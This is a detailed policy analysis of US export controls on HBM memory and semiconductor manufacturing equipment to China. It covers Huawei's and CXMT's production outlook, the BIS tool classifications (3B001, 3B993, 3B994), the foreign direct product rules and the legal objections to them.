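The TSMC dies were due to run out by mid-2026, and Huawei seems to have been preparing for this in its newer designs. The 910C has two processor dies of about 665 square millimeters each, while those in the 950 are about 400. Epoch AI thinks the smaller dies are probably meant to raise SMIC's yield, the share of its dies that work, since a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI assumes that HBM will remain the limit on production through 2028, but says its figures for domestic output are upper bounds if processors or packaging run short first.

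Epoch AI also compares Huawei with Nvidia by splitting the gap in computing power into memory supply and computing power per gigabyte of memory. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can get from Chinese makers, and its chips provide 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte, for a total gap of almost 200 times. Epoch AI expects the memory gap to shrink to 11 times by 2028 and the per-gigabyte gap to grow to nine times, for a total of about 100 times. Weak processors would then hold Huawei back almost as much as scarce memory, and controls on HBM cannot affect the part of the gap caused by processors.

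These ratios leave out the stockpile, smuggled HBM and chips with slower memory. When Epoch AI includes them, Huawei's 2026 output is equivalent to about 880,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a little under 4% of Nvidia's 23 million H100 equivalents.

### CXMT's HBM and Huawei's own memory

In June 2026, Wang and colleagues judged that CXMT was still struggling to produce eight-layer HBM3 reliably and might skip to HBM3E, a faster version. By August, it was making HBM3E in small quantities, according to The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* put mass production in 2027 at the earliest.

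The best recent account is a Reuters report of October 28, relayed by Popa (2026) in *CXMT to start AI memory production*. CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected to begin limited production within two months. Only 20% to 30% of its HBM3E was usable, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix. One of Reuters' sources said CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3 and would probably cost more than comparable foreign memory.

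CXMT's yield is so low because it loses chips at two stages. For HBM3, Wang and colleagues assumed that 35% of the DRAM dies pass their tests and that 70% of the output survives stacking and packaging, which gives an overall yield of about 25% (0.35 × 0.70). Stacking causes heat stress, cracks, warping and bad joints, and each added layer is another chance to ruin the whole stack, so they expected lower yields for twelve-layer memory. At 25%, CXMT would need nearly three times as many wafers as a company with SK Hynix's yield to produce the same number of stacks.

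Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT also devoted only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025. They expected HBM to take 30,000 of 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028.

Huawei announced "proprietary" HBM in September 2025 and has also backed a group working to produce HBM in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei backs HBM memory manufacturing in China to sidestep crippling US sanctions*. Huawei calls the memory in the 950DT HiZQ 2.0 but has not said who makes it. Epoch AI assumes that the 950DTs of 2026 contain memory from CXMT, XMC or smugglers. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year*, wrote in late November that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming a source, and that no Chinese manufacturer was yet making HBM in volume.

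That is hard to reconcile with 240,000 chips containing Chinese HBM by the end of the year, so Epoch AI's figure may prove too high. The 950DT's advertised speed raises another doubt, because Huawei lists it at 4 terabytes a second from four stacks, or about 1,000 gigabytes a second each, while standard HBM3 delivers 819 gigabytes a second. If CXMT's HBM3E performs like HBM3, either Huawei's custom design gets more speed from it or the memory comes from another source.

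### The memory shortage of 2026

Demand from AI data centers made all kinds of DRAM scarce in 2026. This helped the control in one way, because SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron could sell all their output outside China. Wang and colleagues thought the three companies had even less reason to risk breaking US rules for Chinese customers.

The shortage also made HBM a poor business for CXMT. Its average DRAM price rose by about 57% in the first quarter of 2026, and its operating margin reached about 70%, with almost all of the profit coming from ordinary memory. A wafer used for ordinary DRAM yields more than three times as many bits as one used for CXMT's HBM, and it earns a higher margin. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, CXMT planned to spend 29.5 billion yuan (about $4.1 billion) on production lines and research, and did not mention HBM. Wang and colleagues still expect CXMT to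 shift wafers to HBM, because state investors own a large part of the company and the government wants Chinese AI chips.

It is difficult to say how much of China's trouble in 2026 came from the control, because memory was getting more expensive for everyone. Popa reports that Huawei and three other Chinese designers raised their AI chip prices by 20% to 50% in September as memory costs went up. Even Nvidia was considering using less memory in a future flagship chip. But the control put Chinese buyers in a worse position than their competitors, since they could pay several times the normal price through unofficial channels.

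### China's request for relief

China asked the United States to relax the HBM controls during the 2025 trade talks, according to Patel and colleagues. They thought it significant that China did not also ask for looser controls on lithography machines or more access to TSMC. China may have had other reasons for this choice, including what it thought it could get, but the request fits their estimate that by then it had enough processor dies and too little memory to go with them.

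The United States does not appear to have granted it. BIS's largest later concession came in January 2026, when it introduced case-by-case review for finished chips, including Nvidia's H200. The memory bandwidth limit for these chips is well above the 4,000 gigabytes a second of Huawei's 950DT. One aim of the change was to draw Chinese customers away from Huawei. AI Frontiers argues that this makes the control on memory stacks exported separately more important, because Huawei could use the same memory to build competing chips.

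### Whether the control worked or only bought time

Patel and colleagues make the strongest claim about the control's effect. They estimated that with unlimited HBM, Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 instead of about 300,000, and that without foreign HBM, China would have almost no domestic AI chip industry. The 5 million figure is best treated as an upper limit. That many chips would need 40 million HBM stacks, three times as many as China had bought by September 2025, and Huawei would have had to buy them during a worldwide shortage. Even a fraction of that output would still have been a large increase, and Huawei's decision to build half of its 2026 chips around slower memory is good evidence that it could not get enough HBM.

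Smuggling has not undone the control either. Epoch AI considered a scenario, which it calls implausible, in which Huawei spends more than $40 billion to smuggle in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it can get from Chinese makers. Even then, Huawei's output would rise to about 11% of Nvidia's.

Those who think the control only delayed Chinese AI chip production can point to the stockpile, which supplied Huawei through 2025 and part of 2026, and to CXMT, which BIS left off the Entity List. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT's share of the world's HBM wafers to grow from 1% in 2025 to 12% in 2028. The control may have helped CXMT find customers, because Chinese chip designers still prefer foreign HBM3. If they could buy it freely, CXMT would have little reason to move wafers from profitable products to HBM that mostly fails its tests. On this view, the control has served BIS's first objective, slowing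 Chinese AI, but has somewhat undermined the second, holding back China's chip industry.

How long the memory control delays Chinese AI chip production depends mostly on CXMT. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei has only Chinese HBM. In Epoch AI's deliberately optimistic case for 2030, China starts 2 million DRAM wafers a month and uses 30% of them for HBM. Huawei would then produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s a year, less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

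## Which chipmaking tools need a license, and for which buyers

If Chinese companies could freely buy the machines for making HBM and processors, controls on the finished chips would become much less effective over time. But many machines that make advanced chips also make the ordinary chips in cars and routers, so banning them all would have disrupted a large trade that BIS did not want to stop.

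The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorted the tools into two groups. ECCN 3B001 covers tools that it considers exclusive to advanced-node chips or specifically designed for them, and a supplier needs a license to sell these to any buyer in China. The new ECCNs 3B993 and 3B994 cover tools that help to make advanced chips but also, in BIS's view, have legitimate uses in older production. BIS decided that this second group did not warrant a country-wide license requirement or a presumption of denial, so a supplier needs a license only if the buyer is on the Entity List or plans to use the tools for a restricted purpose.

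### One machine, four buyers

Suppose an American company makes two machines. One etches the holes for through-silicon vias and falls under 3B001. The other inspects wafers for tiny defects and falls under 3B993. The company has four possible customers in China.

| Buyer | Etcher (3B001) | Inspection machine (3B993) |
|---|---|---|
| Unlisted fab that makes only older chips | License, with case-by-case review | No license |
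| Unlisted fab that makes advanced-node chips | License | License, because of the end use |
| Fab with a Footnote 5 mark | License | License, because of the buyer |
| Unlisted toolmaker that wants the machine for developing its own tools | License | License, because of the end use |

The two groups formally differ only for the first buyer, but in practice they also differ for the second and fourth, because a restriction on end use depends on what the supplier knows. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* (§ 744.23 of the EAR) requires a license if the supplier has "knowledge" of the restricted use at the time of shipment. For the etcher, the supplier has to apply for a license whatever it believes about the customer, so BIS can examine every sale in advance.

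The same rules apply to American-made tools under 3B993 and 3B994, but BIS treats foreign-made tools more strictly under 3B993. Code 3B994 covers only a few kinds of volume-production equipment, mainly ion implanters and optical instruments that measure the shape of non-planar transistors.

### What the machines do

The etcher in the example makes the holes for the vertical connections in an HBM stack. BIS set three conditions, all of which a machine has to meet:

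- It can make holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide.
- The depth varies by no more than 2% across the wafer.
- It removes more than 7 microns of silicon a minute.

A hole 5 microns wide and 50 microns deep meets the first condition, and a machine working at 7 microns a minute needs about seven minutes to make it. BIS believes a depth-to-width ratio of 10:1 separates the connections in advanced packaging from those in older products. It included speed and evenness because high-volume production requires both. A machine that removes 6 microns a minute could make the same hole in a little over eight minutes and would fall outside this entry, though another entry might cover it.

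Other machines in 3B001 deposit insulating films. Inside a logic chip, neighboring metal wires act like the plates of a capacitor, which slows signals and wastes power. Manufacturers reduce the effect by filling the gaps with a material that has a low dielectric constant, or "low k". One new entry covers machines that deposit such a film and then cure it with ultraviolet light in the same system, so that moisture can't reach it between the two steps. The entry applies only if the finished film has a dielectric constant below 3.0 and the wires repeat at intervals of less than 24 nanometers. It therefore leaves out machines that can manage only coarser wiring, such as that of a typical 7-nanometer process, whose finest wires repeat about every 40 nanometers.

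DRAM needs the opposite kind of insulator, one with a high dielectric constant. Each memory cell stores its bit as charge on a capacitor, and a smaller capacitor holds less charge unless the insulator's dielectric constant is higher. To gain surface area, manufacturers build the capacitor in a very deep hole, which the deposition machine has to coat evenly. BIS put machines for coating holes more than 200 times as deep as they are wide, a ratio typical of future three-dimensional DRAM, into 3B001. It put machines for ratios above 50, which advanced DRAM already uses, into 3B993.

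The legal text of December 2024 left it unclear whether these two DRAM entries cover machines that inject exactly two metal ingredients. Read literally, it excludes them, because it covers machines that inject "more than two", but BIS's explanation described films that require two.

Nanoimprint lithography uses a stamp to press a pattern into a soft coating. Its usefulness for advanced chips depends on overlay, or how accurately the machine places one layer on top of another. A machine with an overlay error below 1.5 nanometers falls under the new entry in 3B001, and one between 1.5 and 4.0 nanometers falls under 3B993. An older part of 3B001 requires a license to sell China any imprint machine that can make features of 45 nanometers or less, so the milder 3B993 entry matters less than it seems to.

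Several other tools come in a stricter and a milder version:

| Machine | 3B001 | 3B993 |
|---|---|---|
| Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, features of 45 nm or less | Overlay error of 1.50 nm or less | Above 1.50 nm, up to 2.40 nm |
| Nanoimprint lithography | Overlay error below 1.5 nm | Above 1.5 nm, up to 4.0 nm |
| Deposition of DRAM insulators | Dielectric constant above 40, depth-to-width ratio above 200 | Above 35, ratio above 50 |
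| Deposition of silicon-carbon films using radicals (highly reactive particles) | Dielectric constant below 4.4, openings under 35 nm | Below 5.3, openings under 70 nm |
| Directional plasma etching | Gas valves that switch in under 300 milliseconds, at least 20 heating zones | Under 500 milliseconds, at least 10 zones |

The second column of limits makes it harder to design around the first. A toolmaker could have avoided 3B001 by selling an etcher with 19 heating zones, but that machine may now fall under 3B993. BIS also deleted some conditions that had little to do with performance. For example, the entries for certain metal-deposition systems had applied only if the wafers moved between chambers in a high vacuum or an inert gas, and BIS removed this condition because the pressure varies from system to system.

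The inspection machine is listed in 3B993 and has no stricter counterpart. The entry covers machines that use light with a wavelength below 400 nanometers, or one of several kinds of electron beam, and can find defects of 21 nanometers or smaller on patterned wafers at least 300 millimeters across. BIS considers the ability to find defects this small critical for advanced production, because a fab that cannot detect a fault in one step will repeat it on thousands of wafers.

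BIS also controlled equipment that makes existing lithography machines faster. An accessory falls under 3B993 if its maker designed or modified it to raise a controlled machine's hourly wafer output by more than 1%. For a machine that handles 250 wafers an hour, that means at least three extra wafers an hour. The gain counts if it appears over any time interval, so a supplier can't avoid the control by averaging output over a year. Speed matters because a fab without the newest machines has to expose the same layer several times. If a layer takes four exposures, 250 wafer passes an hour produce about 62 finished layers.

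### Why BIS moved seven kinds of tool out of 3B001

While it added 24 types of tool to the controls, BIS moved seven kinds that it already controlled from 3B001 to 3B993:

| Old paragraph of 3B001 | What the machine does | New paragraph of 3B993 |
|---|---|---|
| c.1.b | Etches deep, narrow features into insulating layers | c.1 |
| d.14 | Deposits silicon-carbon films using radicals | d.1 |
| d.16 | Deposits silicon-carbon films on a stack of wafers at once | d.2 |
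| f.1.b.2.b | Prints patterns with DUV light, with an overlay error above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm | f.1 |
| o.1 and o.2 | Heats copper, cobalt or tungsten so that it flows and fills gaps | o.1 |
| p.1 | Removes polymer residue and copper oxide before copper deposition | p.1 |
| p.3 | Removes surface oxide or contamination without liquids | p.3 |

Paragraph d.14 moved only in part. A narrower version stayed in 3B001 for the most advanced machines, as the earlier table shows.

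BIS explained that fabs had long used these seven kinds of tool for older chips and that the tools were not tied to any particular generation of technology. The change loosened the rules for American suppliers. In November 2024, a supplier needed a license to sell a copper-annealing machine to any fab in China. From the end of December, it could sell the same machine without a license to an unlisted fab that made only 28-nanometer chips. BIS had reviewed such applications case by case, so the buyer may well have gotten the machine even under the old rule, but BIS gave up the chance to look at the buyer before the machine shipped.

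Most of the newly controlled tools also went into the milder codes. BIS's slides do not break down the 24 types, but the regulation contains about a dozen new numbered entries in 3B993 and 3B994 and eight or nine in 3B001, though some entries cover several types of machine. The list of controlled tools therefore grew, and for a larger share of them the license requirement depended on the buyer. BIS expected the whole interim final rule, including the memory controls and the new jurisdiction over foreign-made tools, to produce only 75 more license applications a year. That number is small partly because suppliers have little reason to apply for licenses they expect BIS to refuse.

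### A machine that can make both old and new chips

The less advanced DUV machines show how hard it is to separate tools by purpose. The regulations estimate the smallest feature a lithography machine can print with a formula:

Minimum resolvable feature = 0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture is how wide a cone of light the lens can handle. DUV machines of this class use light of 193 nanometers. An immersion machine, which has water between the lens and the wafer, can reach an aperture of 1.35, which gives a result of about 36 nanometers. A dry machine with an aperture of 0.93 gets about 52, above the limit of 45.

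Lines 36 nanometers wide with equal gaps repeat every 72 nanometers. The finest wires in a 28-nanometer process typically repeat about every 90 nanometers, so an immersion machine can print them in one exposure. In a 7-nanometer process they repeat about every 40 nanometers, which is too close for one exposure, so the fab has to split the pattern over several steps, called multipatterning. In one version, it prints half of the lines and then the other half in the gaps between them.

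This is why BIS used overlay to divide the machines. If the gap is 20 nanometers wide, an error of 1.5 nanometers uses up 7.5% of it and an error of 2.4 nanometers uses up 12%. The less accurate machine will probably spoil more chips, but a machine with an error of 1.6 or even 2.4 nanometers can still be used for 7-nanometer work. A fab with government support may accept the waste. BIS itself describes everything in 3B993 as enabling advanced production.

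BIS also controlled other ways to improve these machines. 3B993 covers instruments that measure a wafer's shape before exposure, or the overlay error afterwards, so that the fab can correct the lithography machine. Without this control, a fab could buy a less strictly controlled machine and use better measurement to bring its performance closer to that of a more strictly controlled one.

### Can anyone check what the buyer does with the machine?

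A fab that wants one of these machines for 7-nanometer chips can tell the supplier that it makes 28-nanometer ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) mainly responds by naming the fabs it is worried about, so that suppliers need a license whatever the buyer declares. This works for fabs that BIS has already identified, but less well for new companies or unlisted subsidiaries of listed ones. The subsidiaries are harder to cover because BIS has suspended its rule on majority-owned affiliates until January 2027.

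For unnamed buyers, BIS relies on the supplier. Besides the warning signs described earlier, its new red flags cover these cases:

- A customer asks for service on a machine that someone has altered for more advanced work.
- A new customer orders something that the supplier originally designed for a company now on the Entity List.
- The supplier is unsure whether a machine had the license it needed when it was first shipped.
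- The fab has a bridge, tunnel or other connection to a building that makes advanced-node chips.

In the last case, BIS treats both buildings as one advanced fab unless it has issued an advisory opinion that the older one doesn't make advanced chips. This prevents a company from buying a machine for the older building and using it on wafers sent from the advanced one. BIS otherwise counts each building as a separate facility, so a company can run an advanced fab and an older one on the same site if nothing connects them. A supplier to the older building then has to rely on what it can learn about where the machines and wafers go.

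Buyers can also change their plans after delivery. Under the EAR, a change of end use or end user within China counts as a transfer and can require a license, so moving a machine from a 28-nanometer line to a 7-nanometer line without one could break US law. But the supplier may have known nothing about the move when it sold the machine, and BIS has limited power over a Chinese fab beyond adding it to the Entity List.

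BIS has more power over foreign companies that do business in China. In January 2026 it fined Exyte, a German engineering company, $1.5 million after the company's Shanghai affiliate admitted to illegally causing a transfer of semiconductor items worth about $2.8 million, according to the legal blog CM Trade Law. The fine was a little more than half the value of the items. The case shows that BIS can punish such transfers, but only after the goods have moved.

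The objection is weaker for large machines that need regular service, because the fab would have to hide its real production from the supplier's engineers for years. It is stronger for accessories, second-hand machines and equipment the fab can maintain itself.

A BIS license exception for one listed fab requires the supplier to notify BIS 45 days before each shipment, report the installation of a machine within 30 days and confirm every year that the fab is not using it for advanced chips. The exception does not cover 3B993 or 3B994 tools. A supplier that sells a 3B993 tool to an unlisted fab without a license has none of these reporting duties. BIS thus asks for more information about ordinary equipment at one fab it distrusts than about dual-use equipment at all the fabs it has not named. Extending the same reporting duties to 3B993 tools would tell BIS where the machines are, though a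 determined buyer could still lie about their use.

### Parts for Chinese toolmakers

A Chinese company can also try to build the machines itself, using foreign valves, pumps, sensors and power supplies. Under § 744.23(a)(4), a supplier needs a license to send any item that is subject to the EAR and specified on the Commerce Control List, the list of goods with ECCNs, if it knows that someone in China will use the item to develop or produce chipmaking tools. The provision does not cover parts without a specific entry on that list, which include many ordinary industrial goods.

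In December 2024 BIS expanded the list of tools whose development or production triggers the requirement, adding tools in several categories, including 3B993 and 3B994. It also clarified how the provision applies to parts that travel through another country. Suppose an American company sells a listed pressure sensor to a German firm, which builds it into a gas-control unit for a Chinese toolmaker. The sensor needs a license if the American company knows where it will end up, even if the German unit is not subject to the EAR. The provision covers such indirect sales only if the toolmaker has its headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, but it applies wherever the toolmaker develops or produces the tools.

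BIS also stopped limiting the provision to "front-end" equipment, which forms circuits on the wafer. The limit had excluded "back-end" equipment, which packages and tests the chips. Some ECCNs cover both kinds, and BIS was concerned that a toolmaker could order parts for a packaging machine and put them into an etcher. Suppliers no longer have to argue about definitions, but the provision now also affects companies that really do make packaging machines.

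The provision is much stricter than the controls on fabs in one respect, because it applies whether or not the finished tool can make advanced chips. The tools it covers include those in 3B991, a code for simpler equipment that includes machines that print patterns measured in microns. A Chinese toolmaker therefore needs a license to buy a listed American part for a simple machine, even though a Chinese fab that makes 28-nanometer chips can buy some much more capable American machines without one. This makes sense given BIS's second objective, impairing China's own chip industry, because it keeps older fabs dependent on foreign equipment. The military uses of advanced chips alone are a weaker justification for the rule.

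The Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan called for closing loopholes in the controls on subsystems of chipmaking tools, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026).

### The temporary general license for components

American and allied toolmakers also buy parts from manufacturers in China, and the restriction on toolmaking would have cut off supplies to some of them. BIS's temporary general license allows suppliers to keep sending these manufacturers certain less restricted items. The manufacturer must be making parts or equipment at the direction of a company that is headquartered in the United States or in Country Group A:5 or A:6 and is not majority Chinese-owned.

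For example, a Japanese toolmaker can have a workshop in Suzhou assemble a wafer-handling unit that contains a listed American motor controller. If the same workshop builds the same unit for a Chinese toolmaker, the supplier of the controller needs an individual license. The general license lifts only the requirement in § 744.23(a)(4), so it does not help if the workshop is on the Entity List.

The license originally covered items that BIS controls only for anti-terrorism reasons, the lightest level of control on the list. In December 2024, after discussions with industry about supply chains, BIS extended it for these items by a year, to December 31, 2026. BIS also added many of the newly controlled tools, with the same end date. It added all of 3B994, but only the etcher for through-silicon vias from 3B001.

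As of early December 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not appear to have extended the license again. Its large chip rule of November 19 amended ten parts of the Export Administration Regulations, but not Part 736, which contains the license. BIS could still publish an extension before the year ends. If it does not, suppliers will need individual licenses from January 1, 2027 to keep sending these items to the Chinese workshops, and toolmakers without licenses will have to find parts elsewhere.

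## How the rules reach tools made outside the United States

Before December 2024, an inspection machine built in Malaysia with little US content was usually not subject to the EAR, so even a Chinese fab on the Entity List could buy it without a US license. BIS then brought many such machines under the EAR with two new foreign direct product rules and two matching changes to the de minimis threshold.

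The equipment rule, § 734.9(k) of the EAR, covers the more sensitive tools going to any buyer in Macau or a D:5 country. The Footnote 5 rule, § 734.9(e)(3), covers most other chipmaking tools, but only if certain fabs are involved in the sale. Under both rules, the tool must also have a link to US technology, which a single chip inside it can provide.

### Which rule applies to a sale

A seller starts with the tool's classification, because no tool falls under both rules.

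| | Equipment rule | Footnote 5 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tools covered | In 3B001, all of paragraphs c, d, k to n and r, plus items a.4, f.1, f.5, f.6, p.2 and p.4; in 3B002, paragraph c | Most of the rest of 3B001 and 3B002; 3B903; most of 3B991; 3B992, 3B993 and 3B994 |
| Link to US technology | Any one of three | Any one of the same three |
| Destination or buyer | The seller knows that the tool is going to Macau or a D:5 country | The seller knows that a marked entity, or an unlisted fab making advanced logic or DRAM chips in Macau or a D:5 country, is involved |

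Sending the tool through a dealer in Singapore doesn't help a seller who has reason to know where it will end up.

The Footnote 5 rule applies if a marked entity is the end user of the goods or a consignee along the way, even if it is not the buyer. The rule also covers a tool that will become part of equipment a marked entity has ordered. For example, 3B993 includes an instrument that measures overlay errors and is designed to be installed in another machine. If a Malaysian company sells this instrument to a toolmaker in Singapore, knowing that the finished machine is for a marked fab, the rule applies to the instrument.

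At first the rule covered only the 16 marked entries. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended it to any facility in Macau or a D:5 country that produces advanced-node logic or DRAM chips, whether or not the facility is on the Entity List. The extension left out NAND. BIS counts a fab that makes 200-layer NAND as advanced, but if the fab is unlisted, a foreign-made 3B993 tool with little US content and no US-origin chip can still go there without becoming subject to the EAR under this rule.

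A tool that meets all the conditions is subject to the EAR but doesn't necessarily need a license. The license requirements are separate, and they exclude most shipments from Japan, the Netherlands and the other exempt countries.

### The three links to US technology

A foreign-made tool needs only one of these links:

1. It is the direct product of certain US technology or software. An example is a deposition machine that a factory in Singapore builds from controlled Californian blueprints.
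2. It comes from a plant outside the United States that is itself a direct product of certain US technology or software, or that has a "major component" that is.
3. It contains something made in such a plant.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines a major component of a plant as equipment essential to producing an item, including testing equipment. BIS had previously controlled goods because of the equipment used to make them. *Out of Control*, a comment in the Chicago Journal of International Law, describes BIS's case against Seagate, a disk-drive maker incorporated in Ireland. Seagate used machines in Singapore to coat disks and sold the finished drives to Huawei. The drives were ordinary goods with no ECCN, but they needed a license under an older rule for Huawei because the machines were direct products of listed US technology.

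For chipmaking tools, however, the link through the plant has a weakness, because the technology must be on a list that covers chipmaking equipment and related software, not manufacturing in general. A company that assembles etching machines mostly uses lathes, wrenches and test benches, and an American-designed lathe does not count. A toolmaker could therefore assemble a machine without any listed US equipment, even though the machine could not run without chips that someone else had made with such equipment.

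The word "contains" matters because it moves the test from the factory that assembles the tool to the factories that supply its parts. Suppose a Malaysian etching machine has a $5 controller chip made in Taiwan on a production line with one American-designed deposition machine. Neither the chip nor the rest of the etcher contains US parts. But the deposition machine is essential to making the chip, and the chip is inside the etcher, so the etcher has the necessary link. The chip's price and function are irrelevant.

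BIS used this test only in the two new rules. It also defined chip production to include assembly, testing and packaging as well as work on the wafer. So a chip made entirely on Japanese machines can still provide the link if a packaging company in the Philippines tests it on American-designed equipment. The plant can be anywhere outside the United States, including China.

The test refers to any "commodity" from a plant of this kind, not just chips, so a laser diode or a pressure sensor made with American chipmaking tools could also count.

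### Red Flag 26

A toolmaker usually doesn't know which machines its chip suppliers use, and the suppliers may not want to say. BIS therefore added Red Flag 26 to its guidance for exporters. Under this guidance, if a foreign-made tool in one of the listed categories contains at least one chip, that is a warning sign that the tool has the necessary link to US technology.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumes, based on supply-chain data, that American tools helped to make any given chip. The law firm Faegre Drinker took this to mean that BIS intended the new rules to apply broadly (*US Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Semiconductor Production*, 2024).

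The red flag does not itself make a tool subject to the EAR. A seller can rebut it by showing that none of the chips came from a plant with the relevant American equipment, and that no other part of the tool brings it under the EAR. If a machine has chips from 60 suppliers, the seller needs to know about wafer production, packaging and testing for all 60.

BIS provides an optional model certificate for suppliers to sign, but it is designed to confirm that a supplier's product would be subject to the EAR if it went to a restricted destination or buyer. A seller trying to clear a machine needs assurance that the product would not be. BIS also does not consider the certificate sufficient on its own. A seller who still can't resolve the red flag should ask BIS for an advisory opinion or apply for a license.

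Since January 2025, BIS can also notify a company directly that a foreign-made item is subject to the EAR under one of the foreign direct product rules and needs a license. It can do so orally but must follow up in writing within two working days. Sellers must comply with the rules even if they have received no notice.

The presumption is almost as important as the rule because it leaves the seller to prove a fact that only other companies know. Most sellers will therefore probably find it cheaper to assume that their machines are covered.

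### Why BIS also removed the de minimis threshold

The "contains" test has a gap because it covers only chips made in plants outside the United States. A machine made in Malaysia could meet the test if its chip came from Taiwan, but might not if the chip was made in Texas. Under the usual de minimis rule, the Texan chip would matter only if controlled US content exceeded 25% of the machine's value.

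BIS filled the gap by setting the threshold at zero for these tools. Section 734.4(a)(8) covers the same kinds of destination and buyer as the equipment rule, and § 734.4(a)(9) covers the same kinds as the Footnote 5 rule. Each applies if the tool contains a US-origin chip listed in Category 3 (electronics), 4 (computers) or 5 (telecommunications and information security) of the Commerce Control List.

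| | "Contains" test | Zero de minimis |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chip comes from | A plant outside the United States | The United States |
| What brings the tool under US law | The equipment used to make the chip | The chip's US origin |
| US-origin part needed in the tool | No | Yes, at least one listed chip |
| Minimum share of the tool's value | None | None |

With the threshold at zero, a $5 chip from Texas brings a $10 million machine under US law. If the maker replaces it with a Taiwanese chip, the machine no longer falls under the de minimis provision, but the "contains" test probably applies instead.

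In its explanation of the zero threshold, BIS wrote that the provisions covered tools with US-origin chips "or other components", but the legal text mentions only chips. An American pump or valve therefore still counts only toward the usual 25% threshold.

### Three sales

Suppose an American company owns a factory in Malaysia that builds the inspection machine from 3B993, and SMIC wants to buy one.

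1. The factory designs the machine and builds it from parts bought in Asia, so the machine is foreign-made.
2. Machines in 3B993 fall under the Footnote 5 rule, not the equipment rule.
3. The machine contains controller chips from Taiwan. Red Flag 26 applies, and the factory can't show that the chips were made without American tools.
4. SMIC has a Footnote 5 mark, so the machine is subject to the EAR.
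5. Malaysia is not an exempt country, and neither is the United States, where the factory's parent company has its headquarters. The factory needs a license.

BIS may be more flexible on this application than the Entity List usually implies. Unless a marked entity's entry sets a different policy, BIS reviews an application case by case if a foreign-made item performs the same function and doesn't need a license under the same provision. The Malaysian factory could therefore argue that a Japanese competitor is free to sell SMIC an equivalent machine.

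The factory then receives an order for the same machine from an unlisted Chinese fab that makes only 28-nanometer logic chips with flat transistors. Because this buyer has no Footnote 5 mark and does not make advanced chips, the Footnote 5 rule and its de minimis provision do not apply, and the factory can ship the machine without a license. The factory still has to resolve any signs that the fab is misdescribing its production or buying for someone else.

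The 3B001 machine that etches holes for through-silicon vias would be treated differently because it falls under the equipment rule, which depends on the destination instead of the buyer's name. A Malaysian factory would need a license to send it even to the 28-nanometer fab, unless Malaysia had adopted equivalent controls.

For the third sale, suppose SMIC orders a tool that contains no chip. Complete machines without chips are rare, because motors, valves and sensors usually need electronics, but the listed categories also cover some specially designed accessories. The Malaysian factory makes a purely mechanical wafer holder for the inspection machine. Neither Red Flag 26 nor the zero threshold applies, but if the factory uses controlled designs from its American parent, the holder is a direct product of US technology and still needs a license. A Malaysian-owned workshop with its own designs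 and no listed American equipment could sell SMIC a similar holder without a US license, as long as no other part of the holder brought it under the US rules.

### Sales inside China

The Footnote 5 license requirement also covers transfers within China by companies whose ultimate parent has its headquarters outside the exempt countries. Read literally, it applies to a Chinese toolmaker that sells a 3B993 machine to SMIC in Shanghai if the machine contains a chip made with American equipment, even if the machine was built in China and never leaves the country.

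BIS has little means of enforcing this requirement against a company that does no business abroad. It matters more for foreign companies' Chinese subsidiaries, which might otherwise import a machine for an unlisted customer and later resell it to a marked one. BIS said that moving a machine from a warehouse to its originally intended fab does not count as a transfer.

The Footnote 5 rule would cover more buyers if BIS stopped suspending its affiliates rule. It would then apply to any company at least half owned by listed entities, even if only one of those owners had a Footnote 5 designation. For example, it would cover a fab owned 45% by a listed company without the designation and 5% by one with it.

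### The legal objection

A Malaysian workshop subject to the rules may have no American owners, employees or parts, and may never ship anything through the United States. International law normally lets a country regulate conduct in its own territory, by its own nationals, or with substantial effects at home. The United States relies mainly on the "protective principle", which allows a state to act against certain threats to its security from abroad, to control sales between foreigners.

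*Out of Control* argues that the foreign direct product rules for the Entity List now go further than this justification allows. International courts usually defer to a government's view of its own security, but they can ask whether it holds that view in good faith. The comment gives two reasons to doubt the US government's good faith: the rules cover goods with no security significance, and the Trump administration suspended the affiliates rule in return for Chinese concessions on rare earths. It treats the suspension as a sign that the government was using export controls for economic bargaining. The suspension doesn't prove this, since rare earths are also used in weapons.

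The comment also argues that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the president power over items "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States" without extending that jurisdiction. US courts try to read ambiguous statutes to avoid conflict with international law. The Act states that controls the United States imposes alone should be limited to specific security and foreign policy interests.

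The objection is weaker for the December 2024 rules than the comment suggests. Footnote 5 covers only listed chipmaking tools, but the comment groups it with the older Footnotes 1 and 4 and claims that none of the three limits the end product, so that they could cover a laptop or a robot vacuum cleaner. The comment itself accepts that international law would probably defer to controls on specific items that a government has identified as threats. By that standard, the equipment rule is fairly easy to defend. The Footnote 5 rule is harder to defend for the simple tools in 3B991, because an American company can generally sell them to an ordinary Chinese fab without a license, so BIS's case for controlling them depends on who the buyer is.

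BIS answers the charge of overreach by arguing that the rules merely extend the restrictions on American tools to comparable foreign-made ones that depend on US technology, either directly or through a critical component. It also describes the Footnote 5 rule as "calibrated", because it covers only certain tools and buyers and generally exempts countries whose governments can control the tools themselves. The argument about critical components is convincing for a chip that runs the machine but less so for one that lights a display, and the legal text treats both the same way.

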